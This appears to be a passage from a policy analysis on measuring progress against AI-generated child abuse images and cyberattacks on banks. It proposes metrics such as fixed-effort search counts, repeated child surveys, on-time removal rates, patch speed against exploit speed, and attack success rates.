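The number of AI-generated abuse images that analysts find depends partly on how long they search, so a fall in the total may not be progress. If they find 600 images in 1,000 hours one year and 900 in 2,000 hours the next, the total rises by half even though they find fewer images per hour. A charity or police agency could make its counts comparable by searching the same mix of sites for the same number of hours every quarter.

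The Internet Watch Foundation's counts come closest to this, but the published totals don't adjust for search time. American platforms must report the abuse material they know about to a national clearing house, so a rise in those reports may also mean only that the platforms have become better at detecting it.

Surveys of children would be more useful for estimating how many are affected. UNICEF, INTERPOL and ECPAT have surveyed children in 11 countries, and G7 governments could pay to repeat that survey in their own countries every two years. Some children won't disclose what happened, and others won't know that a fake of them exists, but the resulting undercount should stay fairly similar from one survey to the next.

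Governments could also measure how quickly platforms remove an image. Under the American 48-hour rule, the obvious measure is the share of valid requests that a platform meets on time. This would give a victim's family a much better idea of whether removal is "effective" than a compliance score could.

It would still be hard to credit the G7 with an improvement. All seven members made their promise on the same day, so there is no similar group without the promise to compare them with. But members will probably change their laws at different times. If one bans image generators built for abuse in 2027 and another in 2029, researchers can check whether children's reports fall earlier in the first. That would show only the effect of the law, and researchers would still have to find out whether the G7 helped bring the law about.

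### What would show fewer successful cyberattacks?

Counting AI-assisted attacks would involve a lot of guesswork, because investigators often can't tell whether a hacker used AI. It makes more sense to measure the damage from all cyberattacks, with or without AI. For banks, the important figures are how long customers couldn't make payments, how much money they lost and how long recovery took.

Some of this information already exists. EU financial firms must report major computer incidents to their supervisors, who can use the reports to compare outages and recovery times. The FBI publishes yearly figures for losses that Americans report from online crime. Both sources depend on victims to report incidents, and neither reliably distinguishes attacks that involved AI from those that didn't.

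Another useful measure is how quickly banks repair security flaws compared with how quickly attackers exploit them. The International Monetary Fund's finding on how little time suppliers have to fix flaws before somebody exploits them is one of the closest to the G7's concerns. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a public catalogue of flaws that attackers have used, with the date it added each one. Banks would need to report how many days they took to repair the most serious flaws. If attackers typically need five days and banks need twelve, customers are exposed for a week.

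Better AI models let criminals try more often, so a rise in attacks wouldn't prove that the G7's efforts had failed. Suppose serious attempts against banks double from 1,000 a year to 2,000, while 20 succeed in both years. The halved success rate suggests that defences have improved, but the number of breaches hasn't fallen. Governments should publish the success rate, which helps show whether their work is having an effect, and the number of successful attacks, which shows whether the public is any safer.
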